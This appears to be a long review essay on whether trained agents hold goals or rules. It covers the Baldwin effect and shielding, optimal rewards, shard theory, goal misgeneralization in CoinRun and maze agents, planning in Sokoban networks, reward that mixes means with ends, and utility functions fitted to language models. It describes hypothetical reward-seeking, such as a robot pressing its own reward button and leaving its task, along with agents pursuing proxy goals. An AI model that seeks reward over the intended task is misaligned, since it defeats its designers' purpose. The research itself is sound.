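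The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in, carnivores, and walls. Ackley and Littman compared agents that both evolved and learned with agents that only learned, agents that only evolved, agents whose random weights never changed, and agents that wandered at random. Populations that evolved and learned survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that did only one, and learning alone did better than evolution alone.

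Learning alone may have succeeded because a usable goal is easier to get by chance than a usable set of rules. A positive weight on the energy input is enough to make eating rewarding, and a random weight is positive half the time. An action network has to respond correctly to a plant in each of four directions. If it picks a direction at random for each case, it has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right.

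Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the original experiment for reporting few of its settings and no statistical tests. They rebuilt the world with settings of their own and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping a run when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps. They also tried agents whose networks they replaced with a list of two if–then clauses. If the condition of the first clause is met, its preferences among the moves apply, and otherwise those of the second may apply. (The conditions are matters of degree, so that learning can adjust them gradually.)

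| Population | Average survival with neural networks | Average survival with if–then lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 steps | 1,277 steps |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps | 1,149 steps |
| Evolution only | 837 steps | 1,013 steps |
| Fixed random weights | 905 steps | not tried |

The rebuilt world confirms the order of the top three rows. However, neural agents that only evolved did worse than both those with fixed random weights and agents that wandered at random, which lasted 864 steps. Selection probably had too little time to work in 2,000 steps. Agents with if–then lists that only learned outlasted neural agents that both learned and evolved, which suggests that how an agent stores its rules can matter more than whether it evolves. But Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo changed the form of both the goal and the rules, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. They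 also leave interpreting the finished lists to future work, and a clause whose condition weighs 28 inputs may not be much easier to read than a network.

### How learned behaviour becomes inherited

Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population for more than three million steps, far beyond the original time limit. Early agents had to learn to approach plants, and later agents were increasingly born with a tendency to do so. This is an example of the *Baldwin effect*, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could steer evolution even though parents don't pass on what they have learned.

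*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed how large the effect can be in an extreme case. Each simulated organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, each with its own gene. The gene makes the connection present, makes it absent, or leaves it as a switch that the organism sets during its life. The organism has extra offspring only if all 20 connections are right, so having 19 right is no better than having none right. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million. Without learning, selection therefore can't favour any organism over another until one is born, by chance, with the one good combination.

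Even learning by random guessing changes this. On each trial, the organism sets its open switches at random and keeps the settings if they complete the good combination. If it has 1,000 trials in its life and its fixed connections are all correct, its chance of success is about 3% with 15 switches open and about 62% with 10 open. With 5 open, it is almost certain to succeed, after 32 trials on average. Each additional correct gene now improves the organism's chance of success, so selection can proceed step by step. Hinton and Nowlan's population found the good combination after producing far fewer than a million organisms, but never found it without learning.

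Learning also helps preserve the discovery. When a well-adapted organism mates with one that is not nearly identical, the offspring usually don't inherit the exact combination. Without learning, an organism with the good combination has on average fewer than one equally good descendant in the next generation, so the combination dies out. With learning, offspring that inherit most of the combination can learn the rest, and the average rises above one.

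Selection then replaces open switches with correct fixed ones, but Hinton and Nowlan found very little selective pressure to fix the last few. An organism with three open switches needs only eight trials on average to set them, so being born with them already set is hardly an advantage. An animal may therefore inherit both rules and a preparation for learning. Midler and Vazquez (2026) similarly distinguish between treating evolution as choosing a network's starting point for learning and using it to produce a network that already performs a task.

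Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that their example is unrealistic, and that the Baldwin effect is of little interest if evolution can easily find good solutions without learning. The effect, like any inherited rule, also requires a stable environment. In a footnote directly relevant to reducing rules to goals, they note that the organism has to recognise the good combination when it finds it, so the ability to recognise success must exist before the effect can begin. They suggest that some traits animals now inherit may once have been goals their ancestors pursued.

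Suppose a line of foragers likes sugar but has no rule about colour. In each generation, the young learn that red berries are sweet. Those born with a slight tendency to pick red waste less time on sour berries, so the tendency spreads and grows until foragers pick red from their first day. The liking for sugar explains the early foragers' choices, even mechanistically, because it drove their learning, but for their descendants it mainly explains where the rule of picking red came from.

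If the descendants still like sugar, they can unlearn the rule of picking red berries when those berries turn sour. But selection now does little to preserve the liking, because a forager that loses it through a mutation still follows the rule and eats sweet berries. After enough such mutations, the foragers would keep picking red berries even when they were sour, and would have no internal signal that this was a mistake.

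### Good rules that hide bad goals

An inherited goal can become useless or even harmful. Agents with a well-adapted action network behave well even if their evaluation network encodes a bad goal, which protects that goal from selection. Ackley and Littman called this effect *shielding*. They connect their population's long survival with the Baldwin effect and its eventual extinction with shielding.

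Suppose foragers are born with a strong tendency to hide when they see a hawk's shadow, and a mutation makes one forager's evaluation network rate being near a hawk highly. The forager hides so quickly that it is rarely near one, so it is as likely to survive as its siblings and passes on the mutation. Generations later, another mutation weakens the tendency to hide. A descendant that stays in the open for a moment gets a higher rating as the hawk approaches, and learns to stay longer next time.

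Before the second mutation, the forager's evaluation network contains a real representation of a goal, connected to a working learning process. But citing that goal doesn't give a mechanistic reduction of the forager's behaviour, because the goal doesn't drive the forager's choices until the rule fails.

### Evolving goals without hints

Ackley and Littman's agents had an advantage because their evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy, which determine which agents die and which reproduce. Real senses seldom provide such direct information. The review *Learning and evolution* notes that an individual's perceptions indicate only very indirectly how well it is doing, and suggests that evolution may be able to turn these perceptions into reward signals the individual generates for itself.

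*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) tested this in worlds without such hints. Each of the three worlds has four actions and 16 states, numbered 0 to 15. Entering a state adds 1, 0 or −1 to the agent's fitness, but the agent perceives only the state's number, in binary. It can benefit from learning only if evolution has given it a *motivation system* that rates the states usefully. The table gives the average fitness after 200 generations for agents with Ackley and Littman's two-network design and for agents with only inherited rules. In a round of learning, the agent meets each state about once.

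| World | Inherited rules only | Rules and goal, 100 rounds of learning | Rules and goal, 500 rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Learning reliably helped only in small-world. Batali and Grundy's explanation is that evolution can find out which states are good, and the individual can learn which actions lead to them. This helps if each problem is easier than finding the best action for every state directly, as in small-world. In count-flip, the best actions follow a simple pattern that evolution can find without a goal. Learners are also at a disadvantage because their fitness is averaged over their whole lives, including the time before they have learned anything.

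The Baldwin effect appeared in small-world too. Batali and Grundy tried a second design, in which the agent predicts the rating each action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest predicted rating. By generation 400, these agents performed better at birth than those of generation 20 had after 100 rounds of learning.

The same design shows how inherited rules affect inherited goals. With 100 rounds of learning, the agents' ratings were almost unrelated to fitness in count-flip and mod-inc, although the agents did well. When Batali and Grundy gave each newborn random predictions, so that it could inherit only a goal, the agents did much worse but their ratings tracked fitness more closely. We would expect this from shielding, since selection improves a goal only to the extent that the agent's success depends on it.

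### Useful distortions

Even where goals evolved well, they did not match fitness exactly. In small-world, the correlation between the two-network agents' ratings of states and the states' fitness rose only to about 0.7. Batali and Grundy examined one agent closely and found that some of its errors helped it. From state 12, it can reach state 13, with a fitness of −1, or states 14 and 15, with a fitness of 0. Its evaluation network rates state 14 at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as if it were a good state, so the agent learns to go there and avoid state 13. The inflated rating gives the agent a clear training signal when it cannot reach a good state.

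A third design combines an evaluation network with a learned model of the world. The agent predicts which state each action will lead to, rates those states and usually takes the action with the highest-rated prediction. One such agent inherited a model that nearly always predicted a state numbered 8 or higher, even when the true result was lower. In small-world, this error loses no information about fitness, because any two states whose numbers differ by 8 have the same fitness. Because of the error, the agent's ratings of states 0 to 7 are poor but never affect what it does. It rates state 4 (fitness 1) at 0.0016 and state 6 (fitness 0) at 0.0030.

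From state 3, the agent can go to state 4 or state 6. Because its model is wrong, it mistakes state 4 for state 8, which it rates much higher, so it often goes to state 4. With an accurate model, it would usually go to state 6 and be worse off. Its goal and its beliefs work only as a pair, so someone who looked at just one of them would misunderstand the agent, and correcting just one could do harm.

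Batali and Grundy simulated only three very simple worlds and call their generalisations provisional. Some support comes from agents that Nolfi and Parisi evolved in 1993 with a different design, in which part of the network generates teaching signals for the rest. Batali and Grundy report that these agents' learned behaviour also gradually became innate, and that their teaching signals were also unpredictable but useful.

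### The best reward for a limited learner

The agents' goals might have departed from fitness only because evolution had not finished its work. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, removed this possibility by searching for the best reward directly. They define the *optimal reward* for a given learner as

*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)].

Here *r* is a reward function from a permitted set, *h* is the agent's history over a lifetime of learning from *r*, *F* is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into. The agent learns only from the reward, and fitness is used only to compare reward functions.

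One of their experiments uses a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners vary between environments. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. A thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking doesn't directly increase it. If the food and water are in opposite corners, the walk between them takes at least ten moves, so the agent reaches the food before its thirst returns at most about 35% of the time.

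Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The obvious choice, a reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 reward per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on hunger alone included a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because if being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent stayed near the water and ate too little.

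Their agent uses Q-learning, a standard learning method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. With unlimited experience, the agent can learn that drinking is worthwhile even if only eating is rewarded, because drinking makes later meals possible. But it first has to repeatedly drink, cross the grid and eat before its thirst returns. The penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately. Robson's argument for wanting food rather than offspring has the same basis.

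Later work treats this as a problem for designers. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) is about designing rewards for *bounded agents*, which have limited resources. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes a designer who has an objective and must choose which reward to build into an agent. It uses the term *weak mitigation* for the finding that agents with limited computing power can do better with a reward other than the designer's objective. Someone still has to find that reward. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate in their set, which is practical only when the set is small. Barto (2010) instead started from a random reward function and repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that increased fitness, and also found rewards that performed well in the world with food and water.

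An agent given the best reward in the table would therefore dislike thirst, even though thirst is not part of the designer's own objective. How much this matters after a distribution shift depends on the reward values. Suppose thirst no longer prevented eating, so that the best policy was to stay at the food and ignore the water. The agent could still learn this policy, because it gets 1.0 for being fed and thirsty and only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. An agent with a much larger reward for not being thirsty would continue to live beside the water.

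## What does reinforcement learning leave inside a trained network?

In Ackley and Littman's simulation, an agent's goal was a separate network that anyone could inspect. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays outside the agent, and training produces only a network that turns what the agent perceives into probabilities of actions. A mechanistic reduction requires finding something in that network that represents a value and drives the agent's choices, but the network may not contain anything like that.

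### How a reward changes a policy

Suppose the forager's policy depends on one number, *θ*, and that its probability of picking red is

P(red) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*)).

When *θ* is 0, the forager picks red half the time. After each pick, a policy gradient method changes *θ* by an amount that depends on the reward. If the forager picked red, the method adds

learning rate × reward × (1 − P(red)).

With a learning rate of 1, picking a sweet red berry earns a reward of 1, which raises *θ* from 0 to 0.5 and the probability of picking red from 50% to 62%. A second sweet red berry raises that probability to 71%. Picking a sour green berry earns a reward of 0 and leaves *θ* unchanged.

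The reward only sets the size of the change. The forager doesn't have to perceive, remember or predict the reward, and when training ends, only *θ* remains. In a network with millions of weights, the method changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the probability of the action taken. If some weights detect redness and others turn that signal into a step forward, the reward for a sweet berry strengthens both.

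Turner, whose argument about genes was discussed earlier, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that those computations need not be about reward. It therefore doesn't follow from how the training works that a reinforcement learner tries to maximise reward, as textbooks often say. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later discover that the button changes its policy, but nothing in its training so far would make it seek button presses.

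Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. In the home valley, a process that favours foragers with more reward equally favours foragers that pick more red berries. Some learning methods provably reach the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which for a person would include trying every addictive drug.

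Turner proposes a test for whether an agent is after reward itself. If it had to choose between getting reward and completing the task, such an agent would reliably choose reward, so the robot would press its own button and leave the rubbish on the floor. He made his prediction mainly about model-free policy gradient methods, and has since become less confident that it holds for language models. They have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Some critics argue that any learner that generalises well enough will in effect pursue reward. The update rule allows either outcome, so we have to examine the trained agent to find out whether it pursues reward.

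### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope built a theory of human values on this account of reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes their view that values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement. They call these influences shards. For example, when a person tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After enough such episodes, the person has a friendship shard, which favours seeing friends when something brings them to mind.

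A forager might have one shard that favours plans leading to fruit when there is a sweet smell, and another that favours plans leading to cover when a shadow passes. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for and against plans, so the forager's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strongly. The idea has precedents in neuroscience, such as the competition that Stephan Guyenet's *The Hungry Brain* describes in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of the lamprey's brain bid to track prey, flee or cling to a rock, and another region gives the strongest bidder control of the muscles.

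Shards can resemble either rules or values. A shard that makes the forager step forward when it sees red is a heuristic. A shard that compares routes by where they lead and favours the one ending at a sweet bush contains something like a goal, even if it is active only when the forager smells fruit.

Critics object that shard theory isn't defined precisely enough to test. They have asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether a neuron can move from one shard to another, and what observation would count against the theory. The theory doesn't seem to rule out that each shard is a small agent with its own utility function. It also allows almost any set of values, given the right history of reinforcement. Some readers therefore regard it as a vocabulary that someone might later use to state a theory.

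Turner replied that the best way to test the theory is to test its assumptions. If the brain didn't use reinforcement learning, the argument would fail, and if most human values came from specialised mechanisms fixed by the genes, shards would explain little. He added that a theory of how people acquire values should allow many different values, because people have them. This is a reasonable answer about how values form, but it doesn't settle what structure they have. Reinforcement learning could produce a single goal as well as many shards, so confirming that the brain uses it would not confirm that values are separate influences tied to contexts. In a 2023 interview with Pope for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked whether very capable AI would look like a coherent utility maximiser or a mishmash of such desires.

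### The devaluation test

Psychologists who study animal learning distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by training an animal to do something for a particular outcome, then making that outcome worthless. They classify the behaviour as a habit if it persists and as goal-directed if it changes immediately.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, so it came to avoid that kind. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new about the results of pressing. Rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn than if they had come to dislike the free ones. The rats that pressed less must have combined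 their knowledge that the lever produces those pellets with what they had since learned, that the pellets are bad.

More training can remove this effect. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. The extra training had apparently made goal-directed pressing habitual. The result is harder to obtain in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in 2018 in which longer training did not make people's behaviour more habitual.

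In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan connected the two kinds of behaviour with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores how good each action has been. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and works out how good that is when it chooses. Suppose a model-free forager has stored a value of 1 for going to the red bush, where it finds sweet berries, and 0.5 for going to a nut tree. Someone then hands it a sweet berry that makes it ill, so sweet berries are now worth 0 to it. Its stored value for going to the red bush is still 1, so it goes back there. If each visit moves that value a tenth of the way towards 0, the forager will make seven more visits before the value falls below 0.5. A model-based forager predicts that the red bush will give it sweet berries, so it goes to the nut tree on its next trip.

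The experimenter has to specify which outcome the test devalues. If the forager liked the colour red for its own sake, it would keep visiting the red bush after the illness, and an experimenter who had devalued only sweetness would wrongly call this a habit. We also can't tell what a trained network does from the name of its training method. A large network trained with a model-free method might learn to respond to its own hunger, so that its behaviour changes as soon as it has eaten. It might even learn to predict consequences, although nobody built a model of the world into it.

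### Coins and cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere after training, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

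The CoinRun agent is therefore a real counterpart to the one Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which learns to seek red things when its designers wanted it to seek doors. The result is evidence that the agent's goal wasn't the coin, but it fits both a different goal, "reach the end of the level", and a rule, "move right and jump over whatever is in the way". The researchers looked only at behaviour, so the experiment can't show which of these the agent learned. Levels in which the agent had to go left to reach the end would help to tell them apart.

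Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked inside a similar agent in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The agent, a mouse, was trained to find its way through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in a small region at the top right. After training, when the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese if it passed nearby.

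Eleven channels in the network, each a grid of activity laid out like the maze, tracked where the cheese was. Raising the activity at another position in one of these channels often made the mouse head there, although this worked better for some positions than for others. The network therefore represented the location of the cheese, and that representation influenced where the mouse went. But the mouse was also drawn to the top-right corner, which the cheese channels didn't account for.

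This is the clearest early example of a mixture. "Wants cheese" describes one part of the mechanism and "goes to the top right" another, and which one prevails depends on the situation, much as shard theory predicts. The designers rewarded the network only for reaching the cheese. One small network can't show that shards are common, but it shows how the theory's central claim can be tested in a trained agent.

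### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Stronger evidence for goals comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free network that played it very well, and better still with extra time to compute before moving. Its behaviour suggested planning, but a large collection of learned heuristics might have produced the same results.

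Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call such an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions because of them. To find plans, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict information from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Another set did the same for the agent's own movements. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information.

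When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

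They then changed the agent's plans in levels designed with a short route and a long one, altering the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. Interventions in the network's last layer succeeded in 98.8% of cases for routes the agent walked and 80.6% for routes along which it pushed a box. Alterations of similar size in random directions succeeded in about 28% and 4% of cases. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same point as the plans emerged.

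Bush and colleagues have good evidence that plans drive the agent's behaviour, and an agent that acts on a plan for getting boxes onto targets is pursuing a goal in a fairly strong sense. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples. They also leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits the network unusually well, since the game takes place on a grid and the network's activity has the same layout.

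In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of this kind builds its plans. They could read the plan without probes, because particular channels stand for particular directions. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. When they erased what 59 such *path channels* had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to 37 non-path channels.

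The network starts short path segments at boxes and targets. Some of its weights then extend each segment by a square or so at a time, which amounts to part of a model of how boxes move. Obstacles produce negative activity, and the same weights carry it back along the path, so a route leading into a wall fades and another can take its place. If a box has two possible routes, the more active one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but with this change it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board.

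Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that its goal differs slightly from its training reward. Each step in training reduces the reward by 0.1. A learned value that matched this would be lower for longer routes, but activity in the path channels doesn't reflect a route's length at all. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because it connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses competing routes. They used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

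"Get the boxes onto the targets in as few steps as possible" is thus a good description of the agent's behaviour, but only part of it is a mechanistic reduction. The network represents targets and builds routes to them, which is evidence that it has a goal. Its preference for short routes comes from how fast the search spreads, and is closer to a rule. The agent is therefore also a mixture of goal and rule, though with far more planning than anyone found in the maze network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main features in four other networks with different random starting points, so these features are not specific to one training run.

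*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) introduces a more complex environment, ForageWorld, where agents must survive predators and dwindling food sources while seeing only part of their surroundings. It reports structured, planning-like behaviour in model-free agents with memory, based on their movements and on information decoded from their internal states. This is only moderate evidence that the agents have goals, because decoding information, like recording from neurons, doesn't show that the agent acts on it.

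### Values an agent represents but doesn't use

A study of language models shows why this caution is needed. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models, small by 2026 standards, that chose actions in a 5-by-5 grid and a simulated web shop. The models received written instructions but no reinforcement learning on these tasks. In the grid, a model had to reach a goal while seeing only the squares next to it, and it often walked back and forth between the same places.

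Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to rank the possible moves by how close each would bring the model to the goal, given what the model had seen. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe picked the right move while the model chose a wrong one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. The probe also ranked moves correctly where the model had to take a detour around an obstacle, so it wasn't relying only on the straight-line direction to the goal.

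Pushing a model's internal activity in the direction the probe had identified had small and inconsistent effects on its choices, which suggests that the models did not use this information reliably. Luo and colleagues had more success with another direction, which they derived from how activity naturally differs between better and worse options. Using it raised one model's average score in the web shop from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

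These models represent the value of moves, which meets the first half of the definition of mechanistic reduction, but they largely fail the second half. The probe's results alone would not have revealed this failure and might have led someone to conclude that the models choose moves by their value. The study supports a mixed account in which information about value is available but other influences often determine the move. It doesn't show that this gap would remain after reinforcement learning on the same task, because a model that represented the better move but chose a worse one would keep losing reward.

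### Means treated as ends

Even an agent with a real goal may have a slightly wrong one. Rewards often include means as well as ends because rewarding progress speeds up learning, as the penalty for thirst did for Singh and colleagues' agents. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that rewarding means as ends even very slightly can make the policy that is optimal for that reward as bad as possible for the intended goal.

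Their example has three states, which we can picture as a meadow, a cold ridge and a fruit tree. Each step in the meadow has a reward of 0. A forager looking for the path to the ridge has a small chance of finding it on each step, say 1/98. Each step on the ridge has a reward of −1, and the forager can stay there or go on to the tree. The tree has a large reward, say 101, but the forager returns to the meadow after one step there.

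If the forager always keeps going, a round trip takes 100 steps on average: 98 in the meadow, one on the ridge and one at the tree. It earns 101 − 1 = 100 per trip, or 1 per step. A forager that stays in the meadow earns 0 per step, and one that climbs to the ridge and stays there earns −1, the worst possible average.

The *value* of a state here means how much more total reward the forager can expect from it than from the meadow, if it keeps going. Being on the ridge saves 98 steps of searching, each worth 1 on average, so the ridge has a value of 98. The tree has a value of 100, which is its reward of 101 minus the 1 that an average step earns. Now suppose the forager's reward is 97% true reward and 3% value:

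| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge | −1 | 98 | 1.97 |
| Tree | 101 | 100 | 100.97 |

Under the mixed reward, a forager that keeps going earns (1.97 + 100.97) / 100, or about 1.03 per step, while one that stays on the ridge earns 1.97. The best policy is therefore to stay on the ridge forever, where the true reward is −1 per step. With these numbers, staying becomes the best policy once value makes up a little over 2% of the mixture. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed share of value, however small, if the tree's reward is large enough and the path hard enough to find.

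The problem arises because the forager can rarely return to the high-reward state and can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but low reward. The theorem covers only this three-state example, though Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in many environments where both conditions hold. Potential shaping avoids the problem because staying on the ridge then earns no extra reward.

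Rewards that a program learns from people's choices are especially likely to mix means and ends. If someone prefers a clip that ends with the forager on the ridge, she may be thinking of the fruit to come. A common learning method assumes that she judges only the rewards within the clip, so it assigns reward to the ridge itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also judge by future reward, and the method compares enough single steps, the learned reward differs between states by the same amounts as the value function, so means and ends are completely mixed. Something similar seems to have happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent must use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

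A small change to Marklund and colleagues' example shows how distribution shift, which they don't discuss, can turn a tiny error into a large one. Suppose that during training, a strong wind always drives the forager from the ridge to the tree after one step. Its only decision is whether to look for the path, and both the true reward and the mixed reward favour looking, so the forager behaves the same whichever one it maximises. If the wind then drops, a forager with the true reward still goes on to the tree, but one with the mixed reward stays on the ridge and gets the worst possible result.

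The arithmetic shows where the error was hiding. The two rewards differ by 2.97 on the ridge, by 0.03 at the tree and not at all in the meadow. In training, the forager spends one step in 100 on the ridge and one at the tree, so the average difference is 0.03 per step. After the wind drops, the forager with the mixed reward spends practically all its time on the ridge, and the average difference is 2.97, or 99 times as large. More generally, if *e*(*s*) is the size of the error in state *s*, and the agent spends a share *d*(*s*) of its time there in training and *d*′(*s*) afterwards, then

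Σ *d*′(*s*) *e*(*s*) ≤ max over *s* of [*d*′(*s*) / *d*(*s*)] × Σ *d*(*s*) *e*(*s*).

The ridge's share of the forager's time rises from 1/100 to nearly 1, so the error can grow up to a hundredfold. For a state the agent never visited in training, *d*(*s*) is 0 and the error can grow without limit. Optimisation makes this worse because the agent seeks out states where its reward is too high.

A limit on the error in every state, including those the agent hasn't visited, would also limit how much reward the agent could lose. If two rewards never differ by more than *δ*, the best policy for one earns at most 2*δ* less per step under the other than the best possible policy. Here *δ* is 2.97, which is small compared with the tree's reward of 101 but large compared with what the forager can earn on average. The guarantee is therefore a loss of at most 5.94 per step, which rules out no policy because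 the best and worst differ by only 2.

The same problem affects anyone who tries to replace an agent's heuristics with stated values. Suppose a third forager has no goal and has only learned to look for the path and keep walking. During training, the mixed reward describes its behaviour perfectly. When the wind drops, someone relying on that description will expect the forager to settle on the ridge, but it will walk on to the tree.

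## Do language models' choices fit a utility function, and does it predict what they do?

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, fit a utility function to some of its answers and check whether the function predicts the rest. Several recent models do well on this test. The fitted utilities are less reliable when researchers vary the outcomes slightly, and so far have not predicted whether a model works better for an outcome it prefers.

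### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times and listed each outcome first in half of the trials, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent between the two outcomes.

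The answers to a question often vary, so the utility function has to allow for chance. In a *random-utility model*, the utility of an outcome fluctuates from one choice to the next, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. Mazeika and colleagues used a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of outcome *x* follows a bell curve with average *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

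P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until these probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

Suppose the utilities of a coffee mug, $5,000 and the discovery of a new particle have averages of 0, 1 and 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula implies that the model chooses the money over the mug, and the discovery over the money, 84% of the time each. It also implies that the model chooses the discovery over the mug 98% of the time, even if nobody has asked about that pair.

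The main test uses such *held-out* pairs, which play no part in the fitting. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 possible pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues fit the utilities to about 9,000 of them by default. This gives 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. A list of observed answers has no entry for a pair nobody asked about, so if the utilities predict held-out choices, they achieve a limited predictive reduction. It covers only new pairs of the same 500 outcomes, because the fitted function has no numbers for any other outcome.

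The utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and in 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy also tended to be higher for more capable models. Its correlation with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 0.76 across the models.

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence more directly by checking how often a model's pairwise choices among three outcomes formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each choice were a coin toss, a quarter of triples would form cycles, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

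The same method gives similar results for a later model. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had GPT-5.1 choose between every pair of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times per pair, and reports 99.78% transitivity and 92.79% accuracy. He describes accuracy as agreement between the fitted utilities and the observed choices, which is an easier test than predicting held-out pairs. But his scenarios all concern one subject, so many of the choices were probably closer than one between a mug and a scientific discovery.

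### Lotteries, means and open questions

A good fit shows that a model ranks outcomes consistently, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also requires a lottery's utility to equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, among the options. The lotteries' utilities were closer to these averages in more capable models. The same was true, though less strongly, when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be an average over the possible candidates. This agreement is better evidence of a utility function than the fit alone, because an arbitrary ranking of outcomes would not produce it.

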